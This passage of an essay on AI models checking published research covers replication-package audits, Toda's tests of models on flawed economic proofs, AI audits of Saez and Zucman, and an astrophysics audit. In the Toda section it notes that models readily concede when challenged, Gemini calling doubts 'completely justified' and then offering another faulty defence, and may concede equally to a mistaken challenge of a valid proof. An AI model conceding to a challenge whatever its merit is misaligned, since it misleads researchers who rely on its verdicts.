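- a poor summary of the paper's methods;
- an agent that didn't follow the summary.

Most of the disagreements arose because papers didn't describe their methods fully enough. The agents caused a smaller number. An incomplete description prevents readers from knowing exactly what the authors did, but it doesn't make the result wrong. The agent that identifies the source of each disagreement is a language model, so its verdicts also need checking. A person can do this fairly quickly by reading the two pieces of code it points to.

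### Thousands of replication packages

Schwartz and colleagues worked from replication packages, the files of data and code that authors deposit with a journal. Their workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 published articles or their appendices. This total doesn't distinguish a wrong digit in an appendix from a headline estimate that the code doesn't produce.

The workflow also tested how much the results depend on single units of data, such as one person or one country. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100 percent. This count can include unimportant changes, because an article may report a hundred estimates, and one close to zero can easily double. If an effect rises from 0.01 to 0.021, it has changed by 110 percent but may still be too small to matter. The finding is more worrying when the fragile estimate appears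 in the abstract.

Schwartz and colleagues then had the language model propose extensions, meaning new analyses that weren't in the original article but fit its goals and assumptions. The model proposed extensions for 923 articles, but that figure doesn't show how many of them an economist would find useful or correct. An extension that keeps the original assumptions also keeps any bias they cause. If a study's comparison group followed a different trend from the treated group, estimating the effect separately for men and women gives two biased estimates instead of one.

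The workflow's improvements to the code are easier to judge, because anyone can run both versions and compare their speed and accuracy. In 496 articles, the workflow made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy.

All these tests reuse the authors' data, but Schwartz and colleagues cite a 2026 finance project by Muravyev that rebuilt the main results of 1,328 articles from the underlying databases. The project also re-estimated 1,005 of them with data from later years.

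### Finding a flaw without being told where it is

Economic theory should be easier for verifiers, since a proof is either valid or not. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) tested several models on four published theory papers, each with an error he had helped identify or correct.

The main test used a 1985 article on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel prize. The article has more than 2,000 citations, and in May 2026 Toda and a co-author published a correction to one of its propositions. Toda tried Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Refine, the tool used to scan 100 papers from leading journals. At first, none of them found the error. Refine flagged several issues, but none looked serious to Toda. ChatGPT Pro flagged a missing step but described the result and its core logic as correct.

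Toda then pointed to the step he doubted. ChatGPT Pro replied that the step didn't follow, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Toda had switched off its memory and web search, and the counterexample differed from the published one, so he is reasonably confident that the model derived it. However, a draft of the correction had been public since July 2025.

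ChatGPT Pro did better on a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. Toda asked it to check the proof of Proposition 4, and it found the error straight away. The proof assumed that a sequence that never settles down must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT Pro gave this counterexample:

a(t) = sin(log(t + 1))

The values move back and forth between −1 and 1 forever, but the step from t − 1 to t is at most 1/t, so the steps shrink towards zero. ChatGPT Pro also proved the proposition correctly, and Toda found its proof more elegant than his own published correction. That correction dates from 2023, so it may have been in the model's training data.

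Toda concludes that the models make it easier to check a suspected flaw but don't find the flaw without substantial human guidance. The Kocherlakota case shows that this is a little too pessimistic, because software could supply the same guidance by asking the models about each proposition in turn.

False alarms would be the harder problem. Toda tested only papers with known errors, and the models often conceded when he challenged them. Gemini called his scepticism "completely justified" and then offered another faulty defence of the proof. Conceding was correct because Toda was right, but the models might concede just as easily to someone who challenged a valid proof. A fair test would include valid proofs and mistaken challenges.

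### What happens when authors use the same checkers

Mathematicians report better results. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of interest. The AI flagged an error in each of five papers, including one of his own, and he confirmed that all five errors were real. Nobody knows how many errors it missed in the other papers.

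Authors can also run a checker before they publish. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now do this and sometimes catch serious mistakes. He also reports the results of searching mathematics papers for counterexamples.

| | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
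| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Gap in the wording, but clear intent | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last figure in the second column represents only two papers, so the fall in major errors is uncertain. The rise in papers with no counterexample is much clearer, and checks by authors could explain it.

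If authors check their drafts with a model similar to the one used in the scan, their papers will improve, but the scan will become less informative because only the errors that the model can't find will remain. The same would happen with a pipeline that revises every draft until a verifier finds no more errors. A low error count from a similar verifier would then be poor evidence that the paper was right.

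### An audit of two economists' papers

In October 2026 an anonymous author posted an audit called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. Saez and Zucman study inequality and the taxation of the rich, and politicians on both sides argue about their findings. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra separately audited 138 of their papers, many written with other economists. A third agent then tried to refute each reported problem, discarded the ones it refuted, and graded the rest.

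The audit lists 2,035 problems, about 15 per paper, and classifies 147 as serious enough to change a headline number. It reports that 97 percent of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction exaggerate the paper's claim.

Readers can easily check some of the audit's findings by opening the cited study and redoing the calculation. For example, one paper estimates that a minimum tax on very rich British households would raise about £10 billion. According to the audit, the paper assumes that these households already pay income tax equal to 0.2 percent of their wealth, but the study it cites uses 1.2 percent for those worth between £100 million and £1 billion. Using the cited study's figures, the audit estimates revenue of about £8 billion.

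Other findings are disagreements about method. A paper on Danish pensioners compares the same people in their early sixties and early seventies, and assumes that without the policy their savings would have looked the same at both ages. The audit grades this as a moderate problem, and it may well be one, but no file records what those pensioners would otherwise have saved. Another paper counts corporate tax as paid entirely by shareholders. The audit flags this because government agencies assign part of the tax to workers and other investors. Economists have argued for decades about who bears this tax, and assigning part of it to other groups reduces the measured fall in the top 1 percent's tax rate from 13 points to between 8 and 10.

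The 97 percent figure is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. An error that makes the claim too modest doesn't undermine it, so the agent may have graded many such errors as minor and so excluded them from the calculation. The auditors may also have looked harder for reasons to doubt each claim than for reasons to strengthen it. Running the same audit on economists who reach the opposite conclusions would help show whether the pattern is specific to Saez and Zucman.

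In *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, a blog post with the same title as the audit, Cowen (2026) called for "a radical revaluation of this work" and of the related policy arguments. Zucman replied publicly the next day. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) quotes his reply that researchers around the world have scrutinised the work for years and that its code and data are public. Zucman also called the promotion of the audit a hit job. The reply Kelkar quotes defends how the research was done but doesn't discuss individual findings.

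Kelkar notes that the auditor shared no data or code. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is otherwise hopeful about AI replications, considers this reason enough to ignore the exercise. That may go too far for findings such as the British tax estimate, which readers can check without the auditor's files. But it is fair for the totals, since nobody outside the project can tell how many of the 147 major errors are real. Specialists could estimate this by checking a random sample. If they confirmed 40 of 50, the estimated precision would be about 80 percent, plus or minus roughly 11 points.

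### The astrophysics audit

The claim about 872 major errors in astrophysics, which appeared a few weeks later, had a similar weakness. Durrett also shows how the announcement made the audit seem larger than it was. The stated total was 50,000 audited papers, but nearly all of them received only a quick screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The detailed check covered only 659 papers, so it reported 132 errors per 100 papers, whereas 872 errors in 50,000 papers would be fewer than two per 100.

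A rate that high could mean that the most-cited astrophysics papers are full of major errors or that the verifier raises many false alarms. Paul Torrey, the astrophysicist who rejected the first claim on the list, noted that its proposed correction wasn't a complete sentence. Durrett observes that people spent time fixing the AI's errors, although the project was supposed to save them the work of fixing errors in papers.

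### What a checker can settle

A verifier can settle a question when the answer is in something it can open or run, such as the code, the data or a cited study. Competent people who disagree about what one of these contains can usually agree after checking it. But no file shows what teenage employment would have been without a higher minimum wage, so even a perfect verifier of this kind would pass the invented paper that reports an effect of +1.

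A verifier can still give an opinion on the comparison group, and it may be a good one, but its quality is hard to measure. A benchmark can include design errors that break a clear rule, such as a comparison group containing regions that also raised their minimum wage. But most disputed designs have no agreed answer to score against. *Seeking scientific consensus*, by Buchner, Rose and colleagues, collected the views of 352 experts on a famous 2001 article by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, which used the death rates of European settlers as an instrument to estimate how institutions affect national income. David Albouy challenged the article's data in a 2012 replication. The experts reached no consensus on whether the original result survived, although they leaned slightly towards Albouy. A benchmark that marked either answer as correct would be measuring whether verifiers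 agreed with the people who built it.

As verifiers improve, unsettled questions of this kind will make up a larger share of the remaining problems. Suppose that among 1,000 papers, 600 have a coding error and 200 have an invalid comparison group. If a verifier finds 99 percent of the coding errors and the authors correct them, six coding errors remain, along with all 200 invalid comparison groups, which now account for 97 percent of the faults.

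Verifiers could reduce that number by collecting evidence for a person to weigh. For the minimum-wage paper, a verifier could plot employment in both regions over the previous ten years, search for other policies that began in the same month, and find out what legislators said about the labour market when they voted. It could also calculate how far the two regions' trends would have to differ to eliminate the +1. Someone else could check each of these results. An economist who knows the two regions would still have to decide whether a difference of that size was likely.
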